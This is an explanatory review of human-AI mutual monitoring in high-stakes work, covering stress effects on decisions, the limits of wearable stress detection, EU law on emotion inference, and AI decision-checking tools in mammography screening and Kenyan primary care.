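# Mutual monitoring and correction between humans and AI in joint decisions under stress

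## What mutual monitoring means and why stress makes it attractive

In mutual monitoring, a person and an AI system check each other during the same task so that each can correct some of the other's errors. Researchers have proposed it mostly for work where decisions are urgent and mistakes have serious consequences, such as military flying and emergency medicine. The person, called the operator, shares a decision with the AI and can act on its output or overrule it.

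Oregon State University's *Research tackles human-AI teaming for critical decision-making* (2025) illustrates this with an imagined flight. A Black Hawk helicopter pilot runs into severe weather that nobody forecast. Visibility is dropping and emergency checklists are flashing. Wearable sensors detect the pilot's rising stress, and an AI copilot changes the display in the pilot's augmented-reality goggles. It shows a hand pointing to one instrument, or replaces the standard checklist with a few simple instructions. The scenario illustrates the work of David Kaber, an industrial engineer at the university. His methods use a machine-learning classifier to estimate mental workload within seconds from heart activity, skin response, brain waves, blinking and pupil size.

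So far the checking runs one way, from AI to operator. If the AI misreads the emergency and the hand points at the wrong instrument, the pilot has to notice the mistake while still in the state that triggered the help. Kaber would like automation to make this easier by acting as a "personable and honest partner" that asks for help with situations it cannot handle. That would deal with the failures an AI system can recognise, but the pilot would still have to catch the mistakes it makes with full confidence.

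### What a machine could look for in an operator

"Checking the operator" can mean looking for any of four problems. Acute stress is a short-term bodily and mental response to threat or overload. Fatigue or incapacity covers an operator, such as a pilot, who is worn out, asleep or unconscious. Systematic bias is a tendency to err in the same direction over many decisions, such as a pilot pressing on too often when turning back would be safer. A plain error is a single mistake, such as one wrong altitude setting.

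Operator-state monitoring means inferring stress, fatigue, inattention or incapacity from body signals or behaviour. For example, a machine can look for signs of stress in a pilot's pulse, voice or eyes without assessing whether the pilot's decision is right. Bias and error are properties of decisions, so detecting them takes other information. To flag an error, the machine needs its own estimate of the right answer, or at least a rule that the action breaks. To flag a bias, it usually also needs a series of past decisions.

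The distinction between a person's state and their decision matters because people can decide well under stress and badly without it. A pilot may fly perfectly well while frightened, or head for the wrong valley while calm and rested. It is therefore a mistake, though an easy one, to treat a stress alarm as an error alarm.

### The model from human crews

The idea that teammates should watch each other is much older than AI copilots. Salas, Sims and Burke (2005), in *Is there a "Big Five" in Teamwork?*, reviewed twenty years of research on teams, including more than 138 models of what makes them effective, and reduced it to five components: team leadership, mutual performance monitoring, backup behaviour, adaptability and team orientation (roughly, a preference for working with others and using what they contribute). Mutual performance monitoring means that members keep track of each other's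 work while doing their own, to catch slips before they happen or soon after. Backup behaviour means acting on what they notice, by giving feedback or coaching, helping with the task, or finishing it for a colleague who has too much to do. A cockpit AI could offer the same range of help, from a hint on the display to flying the aircraft.

Salas and colleagues expected monitoring to matter more when the task is stressful, and drew their reasons from older experiments. Overloaded team members make more errors. People often don't realize they are performing poorly, so they don't ask for help, which is probably the best argument for having someone else monitor them. Stressed teams also tend to talk less, so members depend more on what they already expect of one another.

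In this model, monitoring improves results only through the backup that follows it, and only if team members trust each other and share a mental model, meaning a similar enough understanding of the task and of who does what. Without that understanding, the person monitoring doesn't know what counts as a mistake. If trust is missing, monitoring looks like colleagues checking up on each other, and people react badly to the help. Backup that nobody needed also takes the helper away from other work.

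Salas and colleagues offered most of this as propositions for others to test. They conceded that monitoring is hard to measure because, when nobody makes a mistake, an observer can't tell whether anyone was watching. Two decades later, *The big five model of teamwork and human autonomy teams* (Salmon, King and colleagues, 2026), a review co-authored by Salas, found 38 published applications of the model. Over half were in healthcare. None involved a team that included an autonomous machine, and few examined how the components relate to a team's effectiveness. For human-AI pairs, the model is therefore a source of hypotheses, and some of them need rethinking. It is much less clear, for example, what it means to trust that a colleague is looking out for you when the colleague is a heart-rate sensor and a classifier rather than a person.

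### What acute stress does to thinking

*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) helps show how much stress impairs decision-makers. It pooled 51 studies with 2,486 participants. The studies exposed people to a stressor, often a mock job interview or a painful cold-water task, and compared their thinking with thinking in an unstressed control condition. The paper expresses each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between the two conditions in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean that stress made people's thinking worse.

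| Ability | What it might mean for a pilot | Effect of stress (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory, all tasks | Keeping readings in mind and updating them | −0.20 |
| Working memory, high load | The same with very many readings | −0.30 |
| Working memory, lower load | The same with only a few | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Cognitive flexibility | Dropping a plan when the situation changes | −0.30 |
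| Selective attention | Ignoring what doesn't matter | −0.21 |
| Response inhibition | Holding back a habitual action | +0.30 |

These effects are modest. A g of −0.30 puts the average stressed person at about the 38th percentile of unstressed people, assuming normally distributed scores. The flexibility figure comes from only six studies with 280 participants, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.58 almost to zero. But the damage to working memory grew with the severity of the stressor, by about 0.13 for each step on a five-level scale, so the effects of a real emergency could well be larger than these averages.

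Stress also improved one ability, holding back habitual actions, though this result is less secure than the others. Dang (2017), in a commentary on *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, argued that the meta-analysis had put many attention and inhibition tasks in the wrong categories, and that the effect of stress on inhibition was still an open question. Shields (2017) replied that the categories followed earlier research and that Dang's alternative had little support in the existing literature.

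Stress triggers the release of the hormone cortisol, but in the pooled data the size of the cortisol response did not predict how much working memory or inhibition suffered. A stronger bodily reaction evidently need not mean worse thinking, which makes it harder to infer impairment from bodily signals. Wearable sensors measure signals other than cortisol, and how accurately those reveal stress is a separate question.

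The laboratory results also fit only part of what engineers fear in the cockpit. Kaber worries about "cognitive tunneling", in which stressed people focus on a narrow set of information, miss the rest and fall back on whatever worked before. Falling back on old habits matches the loss of flexibility. The narrow focus matches less well, because people with poor selective attention take in too much irrelevant information. Shields and colleagues discuss a theory that may reconcile the two, in which stress draws attention to whatever is relevant to the threat. In a storm the threat and the task are nearly the same, but in the laboratory the threat is often an interview panel unrelated to the memory test, so attention to it counts as distraction. This explanation is a guess, and the meta-analysis doesn't test it.

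Time pressure often accompanies stress, but it is a different problem. It means having less time than the decision-maker would choose to take, and a calm person can be under it. In *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, researchers fitted a model in which evidence for each option builds up until one option reaches a threshold and is chosen. With limited time, people gathered evidence faster but lowered the threshold, so they chose on less evidence. They traded accuracy for speed, which they would not need to do with more time. More time is not an obvious cure for stress, because in the meta-analysis, working memory was worse when more time had passed since the stressor began.

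Stress may harm decisions mainly when time is also short. Doroc, Yadav and Murawski tested 42 university students both under stress and in a calm control session. In each packing problem, the students had to decide whether any selection of items could reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit. The researchers report in Pursuit's *Stressed and rushed?* that stress alone had little or no effect. When time was also short, average decision quality fell by five percentage points. Where the right answer was "yes", it fell from 83% to 57%, barely better than guessing.

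The gap between those two figures reflects a bias. Stressed and hurried students said "no" more often, which does a lot of harm when the answer is yes and can even help when it is no. A machine could in principle correct for a bias whose direction is known. It is too early to build on this, because the researchers had not planned to study the combination of stress and hurry and are still trying to replicate the result. Higher cortisol also went with more frequent experience of time pressure, so stress may create some of the hurry itself, which would make the two hard to separate in practice.

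### Putting a machine in the crew

A computer does not get tired or frightened, so it is an appealing partner for someone who does. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, made this case in MIT News' *Stressed on the job?* (2020). Michael Pietrucha, a retired Air Force colonel on the team, said that "teamwork is a two-way street", but that while engineers already asked how people should monitor machines, hardly anyone was asking how machines should monitor people.

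The system they had in mind would first learn one person's normal state from voice, face, heart rate, brain activity and eye movements. It would then look for departures from that baseline and predict which of them would impair performance. William Streilein of the laboratory pointed out that people naturally compensate for stress and fatigue, so the machine should step in only when it predicts that this compensation will fail. This is the right way to handle the frightened pilot who is flying well, but it is also the hardest part to build. The help could range from suggesting coffee to ejecting a fighter pilot who has lost consciousness. The system was still only a plan, and the team was looking for sponsors and had not yet collected its training data.

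Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, studied machines that detect an operator's difficulties and adapt, either as a teammate or as a coach above the team. De Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023), in *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, observed that most work tries to make either machines readable to people or people readable to machines, and argued that both sides should continuously adjust. Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration*, warned that as AI systems become better at influencing people, people need clear ways to influence the systems' goals in return, or the influence will run only from AI to people.

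The operator's check on the AI is weaker than it looks. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reviewed the evidence on bias and rejected the common assumption that a human overseer provides an independent check. People who receive a recommendation tend to anchor on it before gathering information for or against it. When the AI is wrong, they are much more likely to err than people who got no advice; the report put the figure at 30–60%.

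Suppose an operator and an AI each miss one fault in ten. If their misses are independent, both miss the same fault only once in a hundred. If the operator simply adopts the AI's verdict, the pair misses one in ten, as the AI would alone. The difference is due to error correlation, the extent to which the operator and the AI make mistakes on the same cases.

Automation bias is the general tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The National Academies committee describes a helicopter route-planning experiment in which pilots who got a single computed path tended to follow it even when better routes would have saved fuel and time. Pilots whose display showed the constraints and several options more often picked the best route. Overreliance is the resulting mistake in a particular case, when the operator follows the AI and the AI is wrong. An example is an operator selecting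 the wrong object because a display highlighted it as a target.

Underreliance, the opposite mistake, is rejecting the AI when it is right. For example, an operator who has seen one drone misidentify targets might reject a correct identification from another. De Visser and colleagues report a milder form of this from an experiment with four simulated drones. Participants who knew that one drone was unreliable also rechecked the three flawless ones more often than participants whose drones were all flawless did. This rechecking uses up time that an operator in an emergency doesn't have.

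### Three questions for any such pair

The value of mutual monitoring depends first on whether each party can detect the other's failures. The machine has to detect impairment or error in the operator, and the operator has to spot a bad recommendation, perhaps within seconds. Good metacognitive sensitivity, meaning how well a decision-maker's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones, would help both of them. If one partner tends to be less confident when it is wrong, the other can use that confidence to decide which answers to check.

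The operator and the machine can each ignore a valid correction from the other. Some designs address this with an override, which lets one party cancel or replace the other's action. But an override takes effect even if the party using it is wrong. The National Academies committee left this problem open when it asked how much control a human should have over the detection of AI bias, given that the human can be biased too.

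The remaining question is whether the joint decision is any better. The demanding standard is complementarity, which some papers call synergy. It requires the joint decision to be more accurate than both the human alone and the AI alone. Beating the unaided human is not enough, because the AI might have done even better alone. Early evidence was discouraging. In a 1995 experiment that the committee cites, image analysts worked with an automated target-recognition system, and the combination rarely outperformed either the analysts or the system working alone.

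## Inferring an operator's stress from body signals

A machine has to infer its operator's stress because no sensor measures it directly. Sensors measure bodily changes that often accompany stress, and a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples, uses these measurements to estimate whether the person is stressed. Heart rate tends to rise under stress, and heart rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, tends to fall. Sweat glands become more active, which raises the skin's electrical conductance. An eye tracker can also measure the pupils, which widen with mental effort.

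Software first cuts these signals into short windows and summarises each one. *Why Nonlinear Models Matter* (Shahriar, 2025) used recordings from a wristband that samples skin conductance four times a second and movement 32 times a second. Most windows lasted 30 seconds, and a new one began every 15 seconds. Each window yielded 10 to 18 numbers, called features, such as average heart rate and the number of brief peaks in skin conductance. One feature, RMSSD, measures heart rate variability. It is the square root of the average squared change from one gap between heartbeats to the next. For example, gaps of 800, 850 and 790 milliseconds change by 50 and then 60 milliseconds, which gives an RMSSD of about 55 milliseconds.

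The classifier turns the features into a score, and the system compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to help. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (2016) describes such a system for air traffic control. It tracked mental workload, the share of a person's mental capacity that a task takes up, rather than stress. Students wore caps that recorded EEG, the brain's electrical activity at the scalp. Every eighth of a second, the software scored the latest two seconds of signal, and it averaged the scores over 30 seconds. When the average passed a student's personal threshold, the radar screen hid aircraft that would not enter the student's sector, dropped all but the critical alerts and made collision warnings more conspicuous.

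The 30-second average was a compromise. A shorter average would have been noisier and made the screen switch back and forth more often, but 30 seconds is a long time to wait in an emergency.

### Why the test needs new people

People differ a great deal in resting pulse, sweating and fidgeting. If segments of one person's recordings end up in both the training data and the test data, a classifier can score well by learning that person's quirks, and its score is then a poor guide to how it would perform on a pilot whose data it has not seen. The fair test is to train on everyone but one person, test on that person, and repeat this for each participant.

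Shahriar ran that test on three public datasets, alongside a simpler one that trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest.

| What the classifier had to tell apart | Best accuracy, 80/20 split | Mean accuracy, one person left out |
|---|---|---|
| Stress, aerobic exercise and anaerobic exercise | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Students with high and low exam scores | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| A mental task and rest | 0.99 | 0.50 |

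According to the paper, the 80/20 split also kept each person's data in either the training set or the test set. That seems inconsistent with the results, because a classifier that is nearly perfect on a few new people should not perform at chance on the average new person. Windows from the same people were probably in both sets.

Even the lower figures need careful interpretation. The score of 0.71 is well above the 0.33 or so that guessing among three classes would give, but much of it comes from distinguishing people on exercise bikes from people who aren't. In a separate, easier test on that dataset, removing the movement data cut accuracy from 0.92 to 0.77, far more than removing heart or skin data did. The exam dataset covers ten students and classifies them by grade, not stress. The last comparison, between people thinking hard and people at rest, is the closest to a cockpit, and the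 classifier did no better than chance on it.

Leakage between training and test data is common in this field. Sharma, Janakiraman and Chen (2026), in *Machine Learning Frameworks for Wearable-Based Stress Modeling in Naturalistic Settings*, reviewed 34 studies that tried to detect stress in everyday life. In 13 of the 28 where the problem could arise, the same people may have been in both sets. Of the studies they judged free of obvious leakage, five reported plain accuracy. Four of those figures were between 0.51 and 0.74, and the fifth, a perfect score, came from a study with at most 17 people. All five studies assessed stress over a work shift or longer, so their methods would be of little use to a pilot in a storm.

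In *Synheart Capacity*, Debele, Ademtew and Goytom (2026), who work for the company Synheart AI, got closer to what an operator would need. They classified 60-second windows of heart and skin signals, recorded while people did office work undisturbed, with interruptions or under time pressure. Balanced accuracy for stress averaged 0.70 on people absent from the training data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of stressed windows classified correctly and the share of calm windows classified correctly, so guessing gives 0.50. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.98 across the 21 people, and four people scored below 0.57. The monitor would be close to useless for those four, and nobody could know in advance who they were.

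In *Stress Detection from Multimodal Wearable Sensor Data*, Schreiber, Cinar and colleagues (2025) describe a classifier that scored 89% on new people. Another team had claimed 99.9% on the same recordings, but Schreiber and colleagues noted that nobody had validated that result on further data. Their own 89% counted physical exercise as stress, and the movement sensor alone did just as well. When the classifier had to separate exercise, mental or social stress, and rest, body signals alone scored at most 66%, compared with 79% for movement alone. The wristband also lost more than 85% of its data on the time between heartbeats while people exercised, which is a problem for any operator who works with their hands.

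### Who decides what counts as stress

A stress classifier learns from labeled time windows, and laboratory researchers usually label a window "stressed" if they were applying a stressor at the time. Participants don't always report feeling stressed in those windows. In the experiment by Schreiber and colleagues, average self-ratings stayed on the calm and pleasant side of the scale after every task, including the one designed to make people feel judged. In the office recordings, 15 of 25 people reported high effort and low stress while being interrupted, although the training labels counted all of that time as stressful.

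The alternative is to ask people, as Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025) did in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*. For three months, students wore a Garmin watch that computed a stress score from 0 to 100. Four times a day, they also rated on their phones how far they agreed with "I feel stressed right now", from 1 to 7. Of the 781 students, 730 had enough data for the stress analysis.

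Students' self-rated stress and the watch's stress score were almost unrelated. When a student's self-rating rose by one standard deviation, the watch's score rose by 0.026 of a standard deviation. One more point on the seven-point self-rating went with half a point more on the watch's hundred-point score. For a substantial number of students, the watch's score fell as the self-rating rose. The researchers tried 15 ways of aligning the two kinds of data in time, and none changed the overall result. The watch agreed more closely with self-ratings of sleep, where the corresponding figure was 0.26.

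One likely reason is that the heart responds to arousal of any kind. Eiko Fried, a psychologist on the project, points out in Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you’re stressed?* that a faster pulse could mean someone is "afraid or excited". An operator who is enjoying a difficult landing may have much the same pulse as one who is panicking.

This doesn't show that the watch was wrong and the students were right. A single question is a crude measure, and the students mostly reported little stress, averaging 2.4 out of 7, which left little variation for a watch to track. Garmin's formula is also secret, so the problem may be the formula rather than body signals themselves. Siepe and colleagues also suggest that bodily stress and felt stress may be partly different things. If so, a sensor could detect something useful that the person hasn't noticed.

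A serious emergency should also produce a stronger reaction than an ordinary student day, which favours the technology. This difference helps explain why laboratory results look better than field results. In a laboratory, the stressor is usually strong, the researchers know exactly when it starts and stops, and participants mostly sit still. Sharma and colleagues point out that in daily life nobody knows the timing for certain. A cockpit lies somewhere between the laboratory and daily life. The aircraft's records would show when the trouble began, but nobody can schedule a real emergency to collect training data.

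### Why most alarms would be false

Accuracy on new people is only part of the problem. Impairment is also rare, so most alarms may be false. Suppose that stress impairs an operator in 5% of windows, and that a detector raises an alarm in 70% of impaired windows (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 70% of the others (its specificity). Only about 11% of its alarms would be correct. Current classifiers achieve roughly this sensitivity and specificity for stress in new people, and impairment is probably harder to detect than stress.

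Out of 1,000 windows, 50 are impaired, and 35 of those trigger an alarm. Of the other 950, 30%, or 285, also trigger one. So only 35 of the 320 alarms are correct, about 11%. If *p* is the share of windows that are impaired, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the share of alarms that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)).

An alarm therefore raises the probability of impairment from 5% to 11%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 2%. At one window a minute, the operator would get an alarm roughly every three minutes. Debele and colleagues' classifier would do slightly worse. It correctly identified 78% of stressed windows but only 62% of calm ones, so about 10% of its alarms would be correct.

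The table shows how several changes would improve on this, again assuming 5% impairment. Counts are rounded.

| Detector | True alarms | False alarms | Impaired windows missed | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% sensitivity and specificity | 35 | 285 | 15 | 11% |
| Personal calibration, 75% on both | 38 | 238 | 12 | 14% |
| Stricter threshold, 28% and 95% | 14 | 48 | 36 | 22% |
| Two independent 70% signals that must agree | 24 | 86 | 26 | 22% |
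| 90% on both | 45 | 95 | 5 | 32% |

Personal calibration means recording how an operator's body responds in known easy and hard conditions, then tuning the classifier or threshold to that person. The case for it is strong in theory because people respond differently. In the office data, some people's stress scores barely changed between conditions, and two people's scores fell as the work got harder. But calibrated classifiers still make errors. Each air traffic control student had a personal classifier, trained on three easy and three hard minutes, that was right about 75% of the time when checked on those same minutes. In the field studies that Sharma and colleagues reviewed, personalised models had no obvious advantage, though the datasets differ too much for a fair comparison.

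The 90% row is optimistic. According to the thesis *Measurement Criteria for Neurophysiological Monitoring and Neuroadaptive Interfaces*, EEG classifiers reached 80–90% when the difference in workload was extreme but only around 60% when it was subtle.

A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses. The figures in the table come from the standard model in signal detection theory, in which the scores of impaired and unimpaired windows form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. At a threshold that flags only 5% of unimpaired windows, the detector catches only 28% of impaired ones. Requiring two separate signals to agree is just as precise and catches nearly twice as many, so adding a second signal looks much better than raising the threshold.

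The table rests on the assumption that the two signals make independent errors, but heat, exertion or excitement would affect both heart and skin. The problem of error correlation therefore also arises within the machine. Debele and colleagues found that heart signals alone gave a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and skin signals 0.63, averaged over stress and effort, and that the two together gave 0.71.

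A signal from outside the body may be more useful. If the machine checks for stress only when the aircraft's instruments already show trouble, impairment will be more common in the windows it examines. If impairment were present in 30% of those windows, half of the original 70% detector's alarms would be correct.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the machine does next. Afergan (2014), working on a simulator for planning unmanned aircraft routes, suggested adapting only when the system is highly confident, and changing only parts of the display that the user has no reason to monitor. A mistaken adjustment then does very little harm, but these restrictions also limit how much a correct one can achieve, and they rule out anything as drastic as taking the controls.

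### Whether adapting to workload improves performance

An unreliable stress detector could still be useful if the help it triggers is well chosen and does little harm when it isn't needed. Experiments on this have mostly measured workload rather than stress, and their results are fairly encouraging.

In the air traffic control experiment, twelve students near the end of their training each managed two 15-minute scenarios, one with the adaptive display and one without. The display switched to its simplified form more often in the hard part than in the easy part, as intended. Students worked faster with the adaptive display (*p* = 0.045), and in the hard part their EEG showed less workload. Their own workload ratings were also lower, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.068).

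The experiment can't show that the brain measurements mattered. Hiding irrelevant aircraft might help at any time, and the study had no condition in which the simplified display stayed on throughout or came on at random. The researchers argue that constant help would leave controllers with too little to do, but they didn't test this.

An earlier experiment with 36 participants dealt with the problem more carefully. One group did a tracking task that switched between manual and automatic control according to each person's EEG. Each person in a second group received the same sequence of switches as someone in the first, so the timing did not depend on their own EEG. A third group got a random sequence. Adaptive aiding improved performance and lowered reported workload, at least in some conditions, which suggests that timing the help to the person helps. However, the task was a simple laboratory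 one, very different from working in a storm.

*Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task* (2007) reports a significant improvement in a more complex task, operating simulated unmanned aircraft. A neural network detected high workload in real time, and the researchers chose, for each operator, the level of difficulty that triggered help. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled experiments on adaptive automation in industrial settings from 2000 to 2025 and found that it reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. Because that analysis covers adaptive automation in general, it is weaker evidence for body sensors.

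Sensors may not be necessary. In another experiment, a machine monitored people's performance, but not their body signals, as they supervised several unmanned vehicles. They received help when they began to miss changes on the display, and they noticed more changes and reported less workload than people whose help did not adapt.

Workload is easier to study than acute stress because designers can make a task harder and observe the result, whereas frightening people enough to imitate an emergency is ethically difficult. *Combining Machine and Human Intelligence in CPS*, a project at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, with the US Army Research Laboratory, aims to change what cybersecurity staff see according to stress inferred from wearables. It describes a hypothesis and a test task but gives no performance results.

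### A stressed operator may still be right

Even a perfect detector would measure only the operator's state, which is loosely linked to performance. Pütz, Mertens and colleagues (2024), in *Physiological Predictors of Operator Performance*, had 50 people watch a panel of 15 gauges for 90 minutes and click when one reached its limit. Wider pupils predicted faster responses. So did higher heart rate variability, which usually goes with less effort.

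Their explanation is that pupil width reflects effort, and effort improves performance. But harder tasks also require more effort, and people usually do worse on them despite trying harder. Wide pupils can therefore accompany good or bad performance, depending on how hard the task is and how long the person has been doing it. In this experiment, a machine that treated wide pupils as a sign of trouble would have offered help just when people were responding fastest.

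*Multimodal workload assessment during simulator-based instrument flight training* (2026) found that some trainees stayed close to the required flight path despite high workload, while others strayed from it when their workload was only moderate.

The base-rate example also shows that a detector of impairment can be poor at predicting errors. With the same 1,000 windows and 70% detector, if operators made an error in 20% of impaired windows and 5% of the others, errors would occur in about 7% of the windows with an alarm and 5% of those without one. These error rates are invented, but they give impairment a large effect. Even so, nearly two-thirds of all errors would occur in windows without an alarm, because operators are unimpaired most of the time and still make mistakes.

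A stress alarm is therefore a poor reason to overrule an operator's decision, and a better reason to simplify the display or have the AI monitor the operator's actions more closely.

### What EU law allows at work

Some of these systems would be illegal in the European Union. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, unless the system is intended for medical or safety reasons. In its guidelines on prohibited AI practices, published the same month, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, which includes physiological data as well as faces and voices.

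The ban does not cover fatigue detection. Under the Act's preamble, emotions do not include physical states such as pain or fatigue, and one example given is systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. A monitor that looks for a drowsy or unconscious pilot is therefore probably not banned.

It is less clear whether stress counts as an emotion, because the preamble's examples, which include anger, excitement and shame, omit it. Yet the guidelines state that the medical and safety exceptions do not permit general monitoring of stress levels at work, and that a system meant to detect burnout or depression in employees remains banned. Under the guidelines, the safety exception covers protecting life and health but not protecting property against theft, and the use must be necessary and proportionate.

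An employer who scores every controller's stress throughout the shift for wellbeing reasons would probably break the law. A cockpit system that infers acute stress only in flight, to prevent a crash, is much more likely to be legal, though the guidelines don't settle the question and only the courts can interpret the Act authoritatively. It is even less clear whether the ban covers inferring mental workload, because workload is neither an obvious emotion nor a purely physical state. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so the ban would not cover an AI copilot in a military Black Hawk.

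### Operators' objections to being watched

The law addresses one of operators' fears, that their employer will get the data. Sharma and colleagues warn that companies could use stress profiles in decisions about staff. Pilots have particular reason to worry, because a record of frequent alarms might make them look unfit to fly, even if most of the alarms were false.

Some people object to this kind of monitoring in principle. In *Data Driven* (2022), the sociologist Karen Levy describes American truck drivers who see judging their own tiredness as part of their skill, and who resent devices meant to judge it better than they can. Their objection has some merit, since the readings from some devices agree only weakly with what the wearers report. But people often fail to notice that they are performing badly, which was the main argument for having a teammate watch them.

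Monitoring can also add to operators' stress. Ravid, White and colleagues (2022) pooled 94 samples in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* and found that monitored workers were slightly more stressed, with no evidence that monitoring improved their performance. Most of that monitoring did not involve body sensors or offer workers any help, so the result may not carry over to an AI copilot. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that operators will perform the same once they know a machine is measuring their pulse.

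Sharma and colleagues recommend telling people clearly what data the system collects, who can see it and how long it is kept. They also suggest leaving the raw data on the device that records it. Local storage would suit a cockpit, where the AI needs the signal for only a few minutes and the employer doesn't need it at all. Consent alone is weaker protection, because an operator who refuses the sensor may have to give up the job.

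## Checking the decision instead of the person

A machine can also check the operator's decision without measuring the operator. It compares the decision with its own estimate of the right answer and raises an alert only if the gap is large. Such a system can catch the mistakes of calm operators too.

Breast cancer screening offers a simple example. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women in Germany, where two radiologists independently read each woman's X-rays. Radiologists could choose to use software with an AI "safety net". If a radiologist called an examination normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The radiologist could accept or reject the suggestion.

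The software displayed this alert for 2,233 of the 260,739 women in the AI group, fewer than 1%. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer, so about 9% of all alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. In the hypothetical stress detector, a similar share of alarms, 11%, were correct. The 9% is much more impressive, because fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer and a radiologist had just passed these cases as normal. A false alert usually led only to a second look. Radiologists also caught errors by the AI, finding 20 cancers in examinations it had tagged as normal.

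The second radiologist might have caught some of the 204 cancers anyway. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, and they did not recall more women for further tests. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's. But the study had a good way to judge who was right about the women who were recalled, because they had tests such as biopsies.

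### How AI Consult works

Most medical decisions are harder to check than a yes-or-no reading of an X-ray. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, uses a tool called AI Consult to check a much wider range of decisions. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. One clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, estimates in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that her team may see five or six patients an hour. That pace suggests time pressure, though the studies of AI Consult didn't measure stress.

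*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works as a clinician types notes into an electronic medical record. Each time the clinician leaves one of five fields (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medications), the software sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. It also sends instructions that summarise clinical guidelines and give examples of problems at each level of severity. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

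Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a critical concern, such as missing vital signs, and appears as a pop-up. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but can leave the decision unchanged.

Njeri described a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose who she thought had a cold. She got a yellow alert to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The alert worked because she had recorded the heart rate but not acted on it.

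The timing of the check mattered. Penda first tried running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. An earlier version gave feedback only when clinicians clicked a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits. People who don't suspect a mistake have little reason to ask for a check. The green tick was useful because without it, clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming.

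### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. For the others, the software ran without displaying anything, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received.

To measure errors, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They rated each visit's history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. After a first month for getting used to the tool, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in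 about 57% without it and 49% with it.

Two of the physicians rated each of 1,387 visits, and they often disagreed about whether there was an error. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where zero is what chance would produce and one is perfect, was between 0.22 and 0.29. Random disagreement wouldn't favour the tool and would be more likely to hide a real benefit. A shared preference for detailed notes is a more serious problem, because clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, with a median of 600 characters by the end against 490 for those without it. OpenAI also funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

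The physicians' ratings also give an idea of how well the alerts identified errors. The table shows how often the physicians found an error for each final colour the model gave that part of the visit.

| Part of the visit | Last colour red | Last colour yellow | Last colour green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

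A red alert about treatment was therefore a fairly good sign of an error, at least by the physicians' standard. But a green tick was weak reassurance, since the physicians still found errors in a third of those treatments. The colours were no help for tests.

### Ignored alerts

Penda tracked the share of visits in which the model's last response on any part was red. When the rollout began, this share was 35–40% both for clinicians who could see the alerts and for those who couldn't, so the tool was changing very little.

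The system was slow when many people used it at once, and red alerts did not appear reliably, so clinicians had not necessarily chosen to ignore them. Penda fixed the software, and then managers and respected colleagues coached clinicians on using it. Each clinician also saw their own rate of unresolved red alerts and how it compared with their peers'. The share of visits ending in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

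The tool's effect on treatment errors grew at the same time, from a statistically insignificant 4% reduction in the first month to 13% afterwards. This suggests that acting on alerts matters, but clinicians were also gaining experience and learning from being reviewed how to avoid some alerts. Coaching did not work for everyone, and the clinicians who left the most visits in red got worse again towards the end.

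One infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after a visit in the first month. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

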